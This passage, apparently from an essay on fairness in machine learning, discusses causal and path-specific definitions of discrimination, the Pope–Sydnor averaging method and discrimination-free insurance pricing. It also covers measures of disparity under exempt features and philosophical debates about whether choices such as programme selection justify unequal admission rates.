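They prove that under one prominent definition of fairness, the college must give everybody the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. Suppose that a woman who scored 60 on a test might have scored anything from 60 to 65 as a man, depending on facts that nobody recorded, and that men might likewise have scored up to five points lower as women. The definition requires her chance of admission to equal the average chance over the scores she might have had. For the applicants with the highest chance of all, that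 average can match their own chance only if every alternative score has the same chance. The same argument then applies to the alternatives to those scores, and repeating it eventually shows that every score has the same chance.

There is an exception if the alternative scores are known exactly. If every woman would have scored five points more as a man, the college could add five points to women's scores. Chiappa and Isaac's numerical example works because it allows this kind of exact correction, which is hardly ever possible with real data.

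A university can easily admit more women and produce more graduates than it would with a lottery. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men are well prepared, and that 90% of well-prepared students and 50% of the others would graduate. With 600 places, a lottery admits 300 women and produces 396 graduates. If the university instead admitted all 300 well-prepared women, 10 other women and 290 well-prepared men, it would have 310 women and 536 graduates.

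However, this better policy admits every well-prepared woman and rejects 210 well-prepared men. British law would probably treat that as direct discrimination against the men. If the university had to ignore sex, no policy could beat the lottery on both counts. Choosing 600 of the 800 well-prepared applicants at random would produce 540 graduates, but only about 225 of the students would be women. So the theorem compares causally fair policies with some that a university may not be allowed to adopt.

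The objection is also weaker against a rule that forbids only the direct route. A committee that ignores sex and fills its places with well-prepared applicants satisfies that rule. No other policy in this example produces more graduates, so none can beat it on both aims, although someone who cares mainly about diversity might prefer a different one. Finally, the result concerns the design of new policies, so people can still use direct and indirect effects to investigate what an existing committee has done.

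### Is programme choice an effect of sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, challenge the arrow from sex to department. An arrow implies that one thing influences another, separate thing. Causal models also assume modularity, which means that one could change a single arrow without changing the rest of the graph. The paper argues that sex, as a social category, satisfies neither assumption.

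In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If people regard some subjects as feminine and expect girls to study them, those expectations help to make up the category. Similarly, being a bishop does not cause a chess piece to move diagonally, because a piece that moved differently would not be a bishop.

If this is right, the calculation of the direct effect has a problem. It requires us to imagine applicants whom the university treats as men but who choose programmes as women do, while assuming that "man" and "woman" keep their usual meaning. It would also be misleading to describe the 12 indirect points as separate from the university's treatment of women, since a university that neglects a subject because it sees it as a women's subject may be expressing a view about women. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, we should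 ask how the social meaning of a group would change if features like these changed. We can't answer that with a statistical model alone, because we also need an account of what the category means and why discrimination is wrong.

Plečko and Bareinboim answer part of this formally. They agree that nobody imagines literally intervening to change people's sex, but point out that the effects are still well defined once one specifies the model. That is true, though a well-defined effect can still have no sensible meaning in the real world.

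A causal modeller can give a better answer by narrowing the variable. For the direct route, the variable need only be the sex that the committee sees on the form. Researchers can change this entry in fake applications and interpret the result without a theory of what sex is.

The programme route is harder to defend in this way because it has to start from a person's life as a girl or a boy, not from a word on a form. Still, women's subject choices differ between countries and have changed over time. A school that encouraged more girls to take mathematics could change which programmes they apply to, and they would still be girls, whereas a bishop that moved differently would no longer be a bishop. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could reply that such a school would change what it means to be a girl there. The modeller can accept that description and still predict how many more women would get in if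 the committees kept the same standards.

The objection is stronger against the word "permitted". A causal model can estimate that 12 points pass through programme choice, but calling that route permitted is a moral judgement about what the university owes the women who apply.

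## Keeping programme choice while removing its proxy effect

A university can accept programme choice as a reason for different admission rates and still give it too much weight. If past committees favoured men, a model trained on their decisions without data on sex will score applicants to medicine lower partly because most of them are women. This is a proxy effect, the part of a variable's influence on a decision that exists only because the variable reveals group membership. Some methods are designed to remove that part and keep the rest.

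### Averaging over women and men

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to do this for contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores. It works as follows at the university that favours men:

1. Fit a model to past decisions with sex included, so that it estimates the effects of sex and programme separately.
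2. For each applicant, calculate one prediction as if the person were a woman and another as if the person were a man.
3. Average the two, using the shares of women and men among all applicants as weights.

The applicant's own sex plays no part in the final prediction. If μ(x, s) is the first model's prediction for programme x and sex s, then

averaged prediction = Σ μ(x, s) × P(s).

A model trained without sex in effect calculates Σ μ(x, s) × P(s|x), which weights the predictions for women and men by their shares of applicants with the same x. The averaged model differs only in using their shares of all applicants, P(s), as weights. Women are 80% of the applicants to medicine, so the model without sex predicts 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 25% = 17% there. Women are half of all applicants, so the averaged model predicts 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25% = 20%.

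| Model | Medicine | Computer science | Women overall | Men overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sex | 15% women, 25% men | 35% women, 45% men | 19% | 41% | 22 points |
| Without sex | 17% | 43% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 15.6 points |
| Averaged | 20% | 40% | 24% | 36% | 12 points |
| Without sex or programme | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

Deleting the sex variable removes 6.4 points of the original gap. Averaging removes another 3.6 points, which came from the proxy effect. The averaged model keeps the remaining 12 points, which come from the difference between the programmes' standards.

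Pope and Sydnor also aim to lose less accuracy than a ban on contentious variables would. The averaged predictions are three points away from each programme's past acceptance rate, whereas the predictions of the model without programme are 13 points away. Their own data came from an American system that predicts which unemployed people are likely to need help finding work.

At the original invented university, where each programme treats the sexes alike, the two predictions in step 2 are equal, so averaging them changes nothing. Under the belift ratio, programme choice would count against the university in both cases.

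Averaging also avoids a problem with path-specific fairness, which required 700 places when the university had 600. The averaged model raises the women's admission rates and lowers the men's, and fills exactly 600 places.

### The same formula in insurance

European law forbids insurers to set premiums by sex but lets them use many variables that correlate with it and can act as proxies. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (*Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, 2022) call the averaged prediction a "discrimination-free price" and acknowledge that Pope and Sydnor's procedure is essentially the same. They illustrate it with invented health insurance data in which women are 85% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers. The table gives claim rates.

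| | Women | Men | Ignoring gender | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

An insurer that ignores gender would charge smokers for 0.053 more claims than non-smokers. After averaging, the difference is only 0.016. Smokers would pay the rest of the surcharge because, in these data, most smokers are women and women claim more often.

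When a variable is strongly correlated with sex, averaging relies most on the groups with the least data. In the example, the rate for men who smoke is estimated from only four claims, but it gets 55% of the weight in the smokers' price because men are 55% of the customers. One more claim from this group would raise the averaged price from 0.200 to 0.223.

Averaging over women and men is impossible when a value of the variable occurs in only one of the two groups. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college, for which no data on men can exist. One can drop the variable, or make the untestable assumption that the difference between women and men is the same there as elsewhere. This is inconvenient, but it is also a safeguard, because the calculation also fails for an applicant's title (Mr or Ms), which would explain the whole gap under the decomposition of Žliobaitė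 and colleagues.

Averaged prices may also add up to the wrong total. In the smoking example, they cover only 110.77 claims when there were 112. Suppose that at the university, computer science accepts 40% of each sex and medicine still accepts 15% of women and 25% of men. That makes 570 places, but the averaged model admits 600 people. Lindholm and colleagues show that an insurer can fix the total by changing the weights. In their example, raising women's weight from 44.8% to 48.3% is enough, but at this university it would have to be 80%. Medicine's rate would then be 17%, the same as in the model without sex, so the averaging would no longer remove the proxy effect. Scaling both programmes' rates down by 5% would be better.

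The freedom to choose weights therefore matters more than it first seems. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another way to set the premium, and notes that both its premium and the discrimination-free one lie between the best estimate for women and the best estimate for men. In medicine, that allows any value from 15% to 25%.

### Removing the proxy effect can widen a gap

*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) later defined avoiding proxy discrimination by comparing two groups of customers that differ only in how the protected attribute is distributed across the other variables. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it charges people with the same permitted characteristics the same price in both groups.

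We can apply this to two versions of the university that favours men. In the first, 80% of women choose medicine and 80% of men choose computer science, and in the second these choices are reversed. Each programme has 1,000 applicants in both versions, and its admission rates for men and for women stay the same. A model that leaves out sex predicts an admission rate of 17% for medicine in the first version and 23% in the second, so it fails. The averaged model predicts 20% in both.

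In the reversed version, the model without sex accepts 34.2% of women and 25.8% of men, a lead of 8.4 points for women. Averaging raises the lead to 12 points. Applicants who chose computer science were more likely to be women, and the model without sex gave them lower scores for that reason. Averaging removes this effect, which raises scores in the programme that most women choose and widens the overall gap.

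Lindholm and colleagues prove that neither avoiding proxy discrimination nor equalising group outcomes ensures the other. In a simulated health insurer where age and sex were strongly related, the averaged, discrimination-free price produced a larger difference between women's and men's average premiums than the price that used sex or the price that ignored it. It was also the least accurate, with a mean squared error of 218, compared with 197 for the price that ignored sex and 100 for the price that used it.

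Some researchers would rather equalise the outcomes. In insurance, one objection is that this makes the permitted variables depend on who happens to buy a policy. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, imagine two companies that use the same characteristic to predict claims. It has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute among one company's customers and no correlation among the other's. If prices had to be independent of the protected attribute, only the second company could use the characteristic. By the same logic, one university could have different standards for medicine and computer science while another could not, depending on which programmes women applied to.

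They suspect that conditional versions of these fairness tests would behave much the same. This is doubtful when the tests condition on the permitted characteristic itself, because everyone with the same value then pays the same price and the tests are satisfied automatically.

### Tests for a proxy effect

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) bases a test on this idea. An analyst fits the model without the protected attribute, then adds it and checks whether the effects of the other variables change. Adding sex to the model reduces the difference between the programmes from 26 points to 20 at the university that favours men, but leaves it at 20 at the original invented university.

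An alternative test measures how well the permitted variables predict the protected attribute. It can't distinguish between these two universities, because programme predicts sex correctly for 80% of applicants at both. A strong correlation creates a proxy effect only if sex also affects the decision among applicants who chose the same programme.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* recommends the coefficient test for meeting New York's rules, which require insurers to show that their variables don't act as proxies in a way that could result in unlawful discrimination. This recommendation is the study's interpretation of the rules, which don't prescribe a statistical method.

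### Induced discrimination

Computer scientists reached the same formula by another route. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, start from a lender whose clerks set interest rates by salary and race:

interest rate = base rate − salary − race,

where each variable is a score and race is positive for white applicants. Zip code plays no part. If one trains a model on these decisions without race, it learns

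interest rate = base rate − salary − r × zip code,

where r is the correlation between zip code and race. The model has started to redline, although the clerks never did. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination: removing the protected attribute has changed the influence of a variable associated with it. Their remedy, the "marginal interventional mixture", is Pope and Sydnor's average under another name. It replaces each person's race score with the average score, so zip code gets no weight.

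They give department choice at Berkeley as their example of a correlated variable that a model may use. They write that the admissions process "was judged legal", but the 1975 paper they cite is a statistical study by people at Berkeley, not a court ruling.

As the correlation between the protected attribute and a relevant variable increased in simulations, the ordinary model without the protected attribute gave that variable more and more weight. The averaged model kept the variable's weight steady and had a smaller gap between the groups. In another simulation, which contained no discrimination, methods that aim for equal outcomes or equal error rates began to use an irrelevant variable because it correlated with the protected attribute and helped to offset a legitimate difference.

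The tests also used data on reoffending, German credit and American incomes. The averaged model preserved the influence of the variables most closely tied to race or sex, but most of the competing methods left smaller gaps between groups. Which result is better depends on whether those variables should have that influence. The tests don't settle that, since the method was designed to preserve it.

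### How conditioning can miss discrimination or invent it

Averaging needs a model of how past decisions depended on sex. An auditor who only wants to know whether an existing system discriminates might prefer to condition on the acceptable variables and check whether a gap remains. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, show that this test can miss discrimination and can also find it where there is none. They call the acceptable variables "critical features" and aim to measure non-exempt disparity, the part of a disparity that those features cannot account for.

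They use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and one bit if knowing one tells you which of two equally likely values the other has. At the original invented university, the mutual information between admission and sex is about 0.012 bits. Conditional mutual information is calculated the same way within each programme and then averaged. The average is zero here, as it is whenever conditional parity holds.

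Suppose a company shows an advertisement for a programming job to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. If half of each sex has a high score, half of each sex sees the advertisement, so the mutual information between sex and seeing it is zero, even though no woman with a high score sees it. Dutta and colleagues call this masked disparity. Conditioning on the coding score would reveal it, but if the only exempt feature is something unrelated, such as years of experience, the measured disparity stays at zero. Kruskal's imaginary departments hid their discrimination in the same way, by accepting men from within the state and women from outside it.

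The opposite error comes from a coding test that gives every man an extra point. The company notices the bias, reads samples of each applicant's code and hires all the able programmers and no one else.

| Applicants | Test score | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Able women | 1 | yes |
| Other women | 0 | no |
| Able men | 2 | yes |
| Other men | 1 | no |

If the four groups are equally large, the company hires half of each sex, and nobody's result would change if their sex were different. But among people who scored 1, it hires all the women and none of the men. Conditioning on the exempt test score therefore gives a value of 0.5 bits, which suggests strong discrimination against men even though there is none.

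Dutta and colleagues therefore divide the information that a decision and an exempt feature carry about sex. Some is unique to the decision, some is in both, and some appears only when the two are combined. Conditional mutual information adds the unique part to the combined part, and the combined part caused the false alarm in the table. The unique part alone is correctly zero there, but unfortunately it is also zero for the masked advertisement.

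Tracing causal routes can also miss discrimination. Suppose the company with the biased test knows each applicant's ability and subtracts it from the test score. The result is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. If the company hires on this result, it is hiring by sex, but a rule that permits every effect through the exempt test would allow it, because the only route from sex to the decision runs through that test.

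### Six requirements that no audit of the records can meet

From examples like these, Dutta and colleagues derive six requirements for a measure of non-exempt disparity:

- It is zero if the protected attribute has no causal influence on the decision.
- It is above zero if the decision contains unique information about the protected attribute that the exempt features lack.
- It catches masked disparity, but stays at zero when the exempt features fully account for the influence.
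- It equals the total disparity if no feature is exempt.
- It never rises when one more feature becomes exempt.
- It is zero if every feature is exempt.

An earlier version, *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), had only four requirements. It excused some masking by non-exempt features because a mask can be harmless, for example if a company flips a coin to randomise a protected attribute. The later version also counts these cases, since the "coin" could be a coding score.

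Dutta and colleagues prove that no purely observational measure, meaning one calculated from the recorded data alone, can satisfy all six. Suppose two advertisers each record people's sex, a yes-or-no relevance flag and whether each person saw the advertisement, which depends only on the flag. One advertiser sets the flag by tossing a coin. The other sets it to "yes" for men with high coding scores and women with low ones, then deletes the scores. The records look the same in both cases, with half of each sex flagged. If no feature is exempt, the measure must be zero for the coin toss and above zero for the other rule, so no calculation from these records can be right about both.

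Their measure meets all six requirements, but it needs the true causal model, including the unrecorded factors. It divides those factors between the protected attribute's side and the decision's side in every possible way, and takes the smallest amount of unique information. Few auditors could do this with real admissions data. For practical use, they suggest the unique information in the recorded data as a cautious estimate, because it is zero whenever there is no non-exempt disparity. But masked disparity may remain even when the estimate is zero, so an auditor learns little from that result.

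### How much influence an exempt variable may have

Exempting a variable does not remove its proxy effect. Suppose a model is trained on the decisions of the university that favours men, with programme as its only input. If programme is exempt, every feature is exempt, so the sixth requirement forces the measure to zero even though the 3.6 points of proxy effect remain.

The same applies to conditional parity, and so to the approach of Xu and colleagues, who condition on department choice. A model that uses only programme choice satisfies conditional parity whatever weight it gives that choice, even if it rejects everyone who applied to medicine.

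Grabowicz and colleagues criticise path-specific fairness because a decision maker can use a permitted route to discriminate, as lenders did with neighbourhoods, if nothing limits the influence that passes along it. Averaging limits the influence of programme to what it had among applicants of the same sex. Plečko and Bareinboim's rule that a permitted effect must not change in size also sets a limit. The averaged model satisfies this rule, since the indirect effect is 12 points both in the past decisions and in the model's predictions.

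Neither approach replaces the other. Averaging is a way to build a model and doesn't show an outsider whether a finished system masks discrimination. Dutta and colleagues' measure addresses that question but treats any weight on an exempt feature as acceptable.

### What averaging takes for granted

The limit is only as fair as the past decisions it comes from. Averaging prevents a new model from introducing redlining, but it preserves any redlining already in those decisions. If the original invented university had moved places out of medicine because most applicants there were women, each programme would still treat the sexes alike, so averaging would leave the rates at 20% and 40%. A bank that gives everyone in a Black neighbourhood the same low approval rate would pass for the same reason.

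It also depends on estimating the effect of sex correctly. In the earlier example with preparation in mathematics, a model without data on preparation would miss the bias against women in computer science, leaving no estimated effect of sex to average away. Grabowicz and colleagues assume there are no such unmeasured factors. Lindholm and colleagues make no causal assumptions, but their formula would give the same answer in this case.

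If sex has unfairly influenced the variable itself, Grabowicz and colleagues advise correcting that variable before correcting the decision. In their loan example, discrimination has already lowered some applicants' salaries, so the bank should estimate what the salaries would have been without it. They acknowledge that a company can skip this step, satisfy their method and still discriminate indirectly.

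*BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) presents a method for this kind of case. A university wants to select on skill but sees only a test score, which may understate girls' skill. If separate research has shown how scores depend on skill and sex, the method can estimate each applicant's most likely skill from the score. Binkyte and colleagues contrast such scores with programme choice, which Žliobaitė and colleagues assumed to be a legitimate cause of a gap. The contrast comes from that assumption. One can try to recover the true skill behind a test score, but it's much less clear what a woman's "true" programme would be.

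Their method also reads the same score differently for a girl and a boy, which could itself be direct discrimination. Averaging avoids this, because a woman and a man with the same programme and grades always get the same prediction, but the model still needs sex as an input during training. Lindholm and colleagues count a price as directly discriminatory only if it uses the protected attribute to set an individual's premium, but they do not claim that any country's law uses this definition. A rejected applicant to computer science could complain that the university lowered the programme's rate from 43% to 40% after looking at the sex of its applicants. The complaint would be weaker than one about extra points for women, because the lower rate applies to everybody.

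Many organisations also don't know their customers' protected characteristics, especially ethnicity, and may not want to ask. Lindholm and colleagues suggest a version that needs this information only for a representative sample. It trains a model without sex but gives each record the weight P(s) / P(s|x). A woman who applied to medicine would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a man 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, which again produces a rate of 20%. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with data in which the protected attribute is noisy or deliberately obscured for privacy.

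Lawyers have proposed making such methods compulsory. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list among their options a duty to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables, and a duty to collect and disclose data on protected groups. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how strongly a variable may act as a proxy. A cap could require the university that favours men to reduce the 26-point difference between its programmes to 20 points, but it would still have to explain why they should differ by 20.

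## Whether a group's different choices should count

Whichever of these measures or methods is used, someone must still decide whether programme choice justifies different chances of admission for women and men. Philosophers and economists have debated for decades the broader question of how far people should bear the consequences of choices influenced by circumstances beyond their control.

Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, trace the debate to John Rawls. Rawls thought that society should fairly distribute the things people need for any plan of life, but that choosing a plan was up to each person. Ronald Dworkin later argued that society owes people no extra resources to satisfy expensive tastes they identify with, but he made an exception for addictions and compulsions they would rather not have. By analogy, a woman who has always wanted to be a doctor has no claim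 to an easier route into medicine, but one who applied to medicine only because her teachers steered her away from computing has a better case.

### Barry and Roemer on effort

The political philosopher Brian Barry and the economist John Roemer disagreed about effort that is correlated with circumstances. Suppose one pupil studies hard because her parents push her, and another does little because nobody at home cares about school. Barry would credit each pupil with exactly the effort she made, whatever the reason for it. Andre (2021), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, gives two arguments for rewarding actual choices. People have already borne the burden of their work, and they may have less incentive to choose well if they are not fully accountable for their choices.

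The main objection to Barry's view is that it lets people's circumstances affect their outcomes through their choices. If it is unfair for a pupil to do worse because her parents are poor, it is hard to see why it is fair for her to do worse because poverty discourages her from studying. Andre gives the example of a racist boss who has never promoted an employee of colour. A white employee works hard and gets the promotion, while a Black employee sees no point in trying. Barry could reply that the boss wrongs the Black employee directly, so we can object to the result without discounting anyone's effort. But that reply wouldn't work if the boss had retired and the employee didn't know that the new one was fair.

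Roemer divides people into types, or groups with roughly the same circumstances, and then credits them for their effort relative to others of their type. Suppose half the pupils at a well-funded school study for more than ten hours a week, but only a tenth of the pupils at a poor school study for more than eight. A pupil who studies for eight hours at the poor school then gets more credit than one who studies for ten at the well-funded school. Roemer (2009) explains in *How to Equalize Opportunities* that the aim is to make outcomes as equal as possible between types while letting people who try harder than others of their type do better.

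Roemer thinks we can do this without solving the problem of free will. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* first asks what makes free choice morally important, and only then how a lack of freedom would threaten it.

One objection to Roemer's method is that it gives people credit for work they never did. A more serious objection for programme choice is that the method automatically treats any average difference between types as a circumstance, meaning something for which nobody is responsible. It would do this even if women and men simply wanted different things.

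Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe the argument that if two groups have the same potential at birth, it seems unlikely that one would make a certain choice more often unless something outside its members' control had caused the difference. They reply that such a cause need not be unjust. For example, more parents in some cultures read bedtime stories to their children. The children didn't choose this, and it may affect their abilities, but some philosophers don't consider it unjust.

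### Both views at the invented university

This paragraph applies Barry's and Roemer's views to the invented university, which neither of them wrote about. In the original version, where each programme treats the sexes alike, programme choice fully explains the 12-point gap on Barry's view. On Roemer's view, it explains none of the gap, because the difference between women's and men's choices is itself a circumstance.

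To see this with Roemer's method, rank the women by how strongly they lean towards computer science, and do the same for the men. The top 20% of each sex choose computer science and the bottom 20% choose medicine, so people at those ranks have the same chance of admission whatever their sex. In the middle 60%, the women choose medicine and have a 20% chance, while men of the same rank choose computer science and have a 40% chance. The whole 12-point gap is therefore between people who hold the same position within their own sex. (Sex is a natural way to divide people here. Times Higher Education's *All things being equal* (1998) also used men and women as its example when explaining Roemer's comparison.)

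Trannoy expresses the dispute as regression equations in lecture slides on health inequality. In admissions, Barry would consider only the direct effect of sex unfair, while Roemer would also include the indirect effect through programme choice.

| University | Unfair on Barry's view | Unfair on Roemer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0 points | 12 points |
| Favours men | 10 points | 22 points |

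Barry's view therefore supports conditional parity, and Roemer's supports equal overall rates. The two views also lead to very different results on the real figures from Berkeley's six largest departments. With midpoint reference rates, women are 3.5 points ahead on Barry's view and 14.2 points behind on Roemer's.

The comparison with effort isn't perfect, because applying to medicine is not a way of trying less hard. Roemer's method also requires the researcher to say which advantage people should have an equal opportunity to gain. If the advantage is any university place, women at the invented university do worse. If it is a good career, the women who apply to medicine may be accepting a lower chance of admission in return for a more valuable degree. This argument is weaker at Berkeley, because the crowded fields women entered often led to worse jobs.

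### When the dispute makes little difference

*Circumstances and Efforts* (Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy, 2013) measured how much the answer changes for health in France. It divided health inequality into the contributions of circumstances and effort according to Barry's view, Roemer's view and a third view associated with the philosopher Adam Swift, and found that the relative contributions hardly differed. In studies of this kind, effort usually means lifestyle. For example, *Inequality of Opportunities in Health and the Principle of Natural Reward* (Bricard, Jusot and colleagues) compares Barry's and Roemer's views across European countries, using lifestyles as effort and people's parents and childhoods as circumstances.

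The dispute can still matter for admissions despite the French result. The two views differ only by the indirect effect, which is small if effort has little effect on the outcome or depends little on circumstances. Suppose a poor childhood made people 10 percentage points more likely to smoke, and smoking raised their risk of bad health by 20 points. The two views would then differ by only 2 points. At the invented university they differ by 12 points, because women's and men's choices differ so much.

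### What people reward in experiments

Andre tested whether Americans take circumstances into account when they reward effort. Online workers found email addresses for pay, and a lottery set each worker's rate at 50 or 10 cents per task. In the control version, workers learned their rate only after finishing. In the other version, they knew it from the start and completed an average of 16.8 tasks at the higher rate and 5.0 at the lower one.

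Then 653 adults judged pairs of workers, one on each rate. They saw the same combinations of completed tasks in both versions and could divide each pair's earnings however they liked. Anyone who shared Roemer's view should have given more to low-paid workers who had known their rate, because the low pay had discouraged those workers. On average, these workers got 43.6% of the money, compared with 44.1% in the control version. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 0.8 points, so any extra compensation was very small.

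The participants did correct for the difference in pay rates, since the low-paid workers would have received only 31.9% without their help. They also knew that pay affects effort, estimating that workers complete 3.46 times as many tasks at the higher rate, close to the true figure of 3.33. On average, they acted as Barry would recommend, removing the direct effect of the lottery but not its effect through effort.

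Part of the reason was uncertainty about how much an individual would have worked in other circumstances. In another experiment, with 945 people, Andre told some of them how much the low-paid worker would have done at the higher rate. They gave the worker 9.7 points more if he would have worked as hard as his partner than if he would have done no extra work. Andre estimates that 40% of Americans reward actual effort even when they have this information, 28% reward the effort people would have made in equal circumstances, 16% leave the earnings as they are, and 15% always divide them equally.

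Andre also asked 1,222 people about situations like the one with the racist boss. On average, they gave the Black employee 14% of a $10,000 bonus. The share rose by 13.6 percentage points when they learned that he would have worked just as hard under a fair boss. In a separate survey of 601 people, 81% of those who read about this case called the circumstances unfair, but 96% thought it fair that the employees' different choices led to different outcomes.

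People can even hold others responsible for choices that gave them no control. Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2018), in *Choice and personal responsibility*, ran experiments with 422 students and then with 5,757 people from the general population of Norway. In the student experiment, a lottery gave one of two workers 800 kroner and the other nothing, and participants could redistribute the money. There were three main versions:

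- The workers made no choice.
- Each worker made a nominal choice, picking which of two equally likely colours would win.
- Each worker made a forced choice between the lottery, with its even chance of 800 kroner, and a certain payment of only 25 kroner.

The online experiment used smaller amounts in the same proportions. The table shows how many participants divided the money equally.

| Sample | No choice | Nominal choice | Forced choice |
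|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 63% | 42% | 47% |
| General population | 78% | 61% | 58% |

In both samples, participants left about 80% more inequality between the workers, on average, after a nominal choice. After a forced choice, students left almost 60% more and the general population left 128% more. Yet 82% of the online participants in the nominal version said the workers had no control over their earnings.

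These results describe what people believe, and people can be wrong. Picking the wrong coloured ball is a poor reason for ending up with nothing. Beliefs about fairness also vary between countries. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. That difference alone can't make the same programme choice a good excuse in one country and a bad one in the other.

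Setting a policy for thousands of applicants also differs from paying one worker. Andre's participants didn't know what a particular worker would have done at another rate of pay. A university can ask whether bad advice has changed women's applications on average without knowing how each woman would have applied without it.

### What makes a programme choice a weak justification

Roemer writes that most societies hold adults responsible for choices made with adequate information about the alternatives. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, similarly notes that coercion or a lack of information can undermine a choice's power to justify its results, but he doubts that this power depends only on what was in the person's mind at the time. For example, an applicant could know what she was choosing and still have had only bad options.

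Misleading advice is the clearest problem. If a school wrongly tells girls that a computer science degree requires a qualification they don't have, their decision to apply elsewhere is weak evidence of what they want and would be a poor justification for the lower admission rate that follows.

Andre cites several studies that link schooling choices to people's backgrounds. One, *Goals and Gaps* by Carlana, La Ferrara and Pinotti (2022), found that children of immigrants in Italy were more likely to choose vocational schools than equally able native children. The researchers offered tutoring and career counselling to a random selection of high-achieving immigrant pupils. Immigrant boys who received this support enrolled in more demanding schools at the same rate as native boys, partly because it raised their motivation and changed their teachers' recommendations. It had no significant effect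 on girls, whose choices already resembled those of native girls. The boys' original choices would therefore have been a weak justification for any later disadvantage.

But an outside influence does not always make a choice less valid. Altmejd and colleagues (2021) compared people in four countries whose older siblings had just met or just missed a college's admission threshold. If the older sibling got in, the younger one was more likely to choose the same college, or the same subject there. Whether the older sibling just passes the threshold is largely luck, but following them can still be a sensible decision. To discount a choice, we need to show that something was wrong with the influence, such as false information or unfair treatment.

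Expected discrimination is one such problem. Suppose computer science at the original invented university used to reject women unfairly and has since stopped, but many women still avoid it because of its reputation. Without that reputation, 50% of women would apply there instead of 20%. If both programmes kept their current acceptance rates, 30% of women would get in instead of 24%, and the admissions gap would be 6 percentage points instead of 12. Half of the gap that programme choice explains would therefore be a consequence of the earlier discrimination, but a method that conditions on programme would count none of that gap as discrimination.

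Unequal schooling is harder to deal with because it can limit people's options long before they apply. Roemer (2023), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, argues that children below an "age of moral consent" are responsible for neither their nature nor their nurture. But programme choice often depends on decisions made in childhood. A girl who drops mathematics at 16 may be unable to apply for computer science at 18, even if by then she is old enough to take responsibility for her choices. If her school never offered the course she needed, she didn't make the earlier decision herself.

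### Reasons to respect choices anyway

Discounting people's choices can be paternalistic. A woman who says she wants to be a doctor normally knows what she wants better than an admissions office does, and telling her that she would have preferred computing if she had been brought up differently would be insulting. Everyone's ambitions have causes, including those of a man who likes computers because his father did. It is also unclear which group's choices need correcting, since schools may be discouraging girls from computing or boys from medicine.

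Equal overall rates would also be a poorly targeted remedy for many of these problems. If a school steered a girl away from computing, making medicine easier to enter doesn't give her the computing education she missed. The change may instead benefit other women who always wanted to study medicine and were well advised. It would be better to give girls accurate information and good mathematics teaching before they apply. Andre points out that acting early would also be easier to reconcile with the common belief that people are responsible for their choices.

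The university's responsibility depends on what it did. If it published misleading entry requirements or gave computer science a reputation for rejecting women, it shouldn't use the resulting applications to excuse a gap in admission rates. If the cause was a primary school, the admissions committee has done nothing wrong by accepting applicants' choices as they are. The university may still have a duty to help, for example by offering a preparatory course in mathematics. However, failing to do enough about other people's injustice is different from discriminating, and an overall gap in admission rates could result from either.

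### When equal overall rates are morally required

Hertweck and colleagues consider a rule that combines several of these ideas. It requires equal overall rates if and only if the groups have the same potential at birth and either the decision maker measures people's abilities in a biased way or unjust social conditions have made the groups' abilities differ.

They take an example of these two problems from Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020). Suppose women's records show that they repay loans less reliably than men. The records may be misleading because lenders gave men more time to pay. Or they may be accurate but reflect an unjust division of responsibilities, because women are more often single parents.

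Whether a group's different choices should count under this rule depends on one's theory of justice. Luck egalitarians think that inequalities are unjust if people aren't responsible for them. They could accept unequal admission rates if the university measured applicants accurately and the differences came only from choices for which applicants were fully responsible. Few real programme choices would meet that condition. Someone who thinks that parents may pass on their interests to their children could accept many more programme choices as justifying unequal rates.

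Hertweck and colleagues then use two counterexamples to argue that even this rule is wrong. In the first, discrimination has forced the mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies have a severe disorder. Treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes migraines, and a perfect test shows which babies need it. The group living near the factories rightly gets more treatment, because equalising the rates would leave some babies ill or give healthy ones migraines. The original injustice is therefore not a reason for equal treatment rates.

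We can learn little about university admissions from this. With a perfect test, every baby gets what is best for it, so nobody has a reason to complain. A university has fewer places than applicants, and most of the people it rejects wanted to get in. Hertweck and colleagues point out that a place on a course that is too demanding can harm a student, but this applies to only some rejections.

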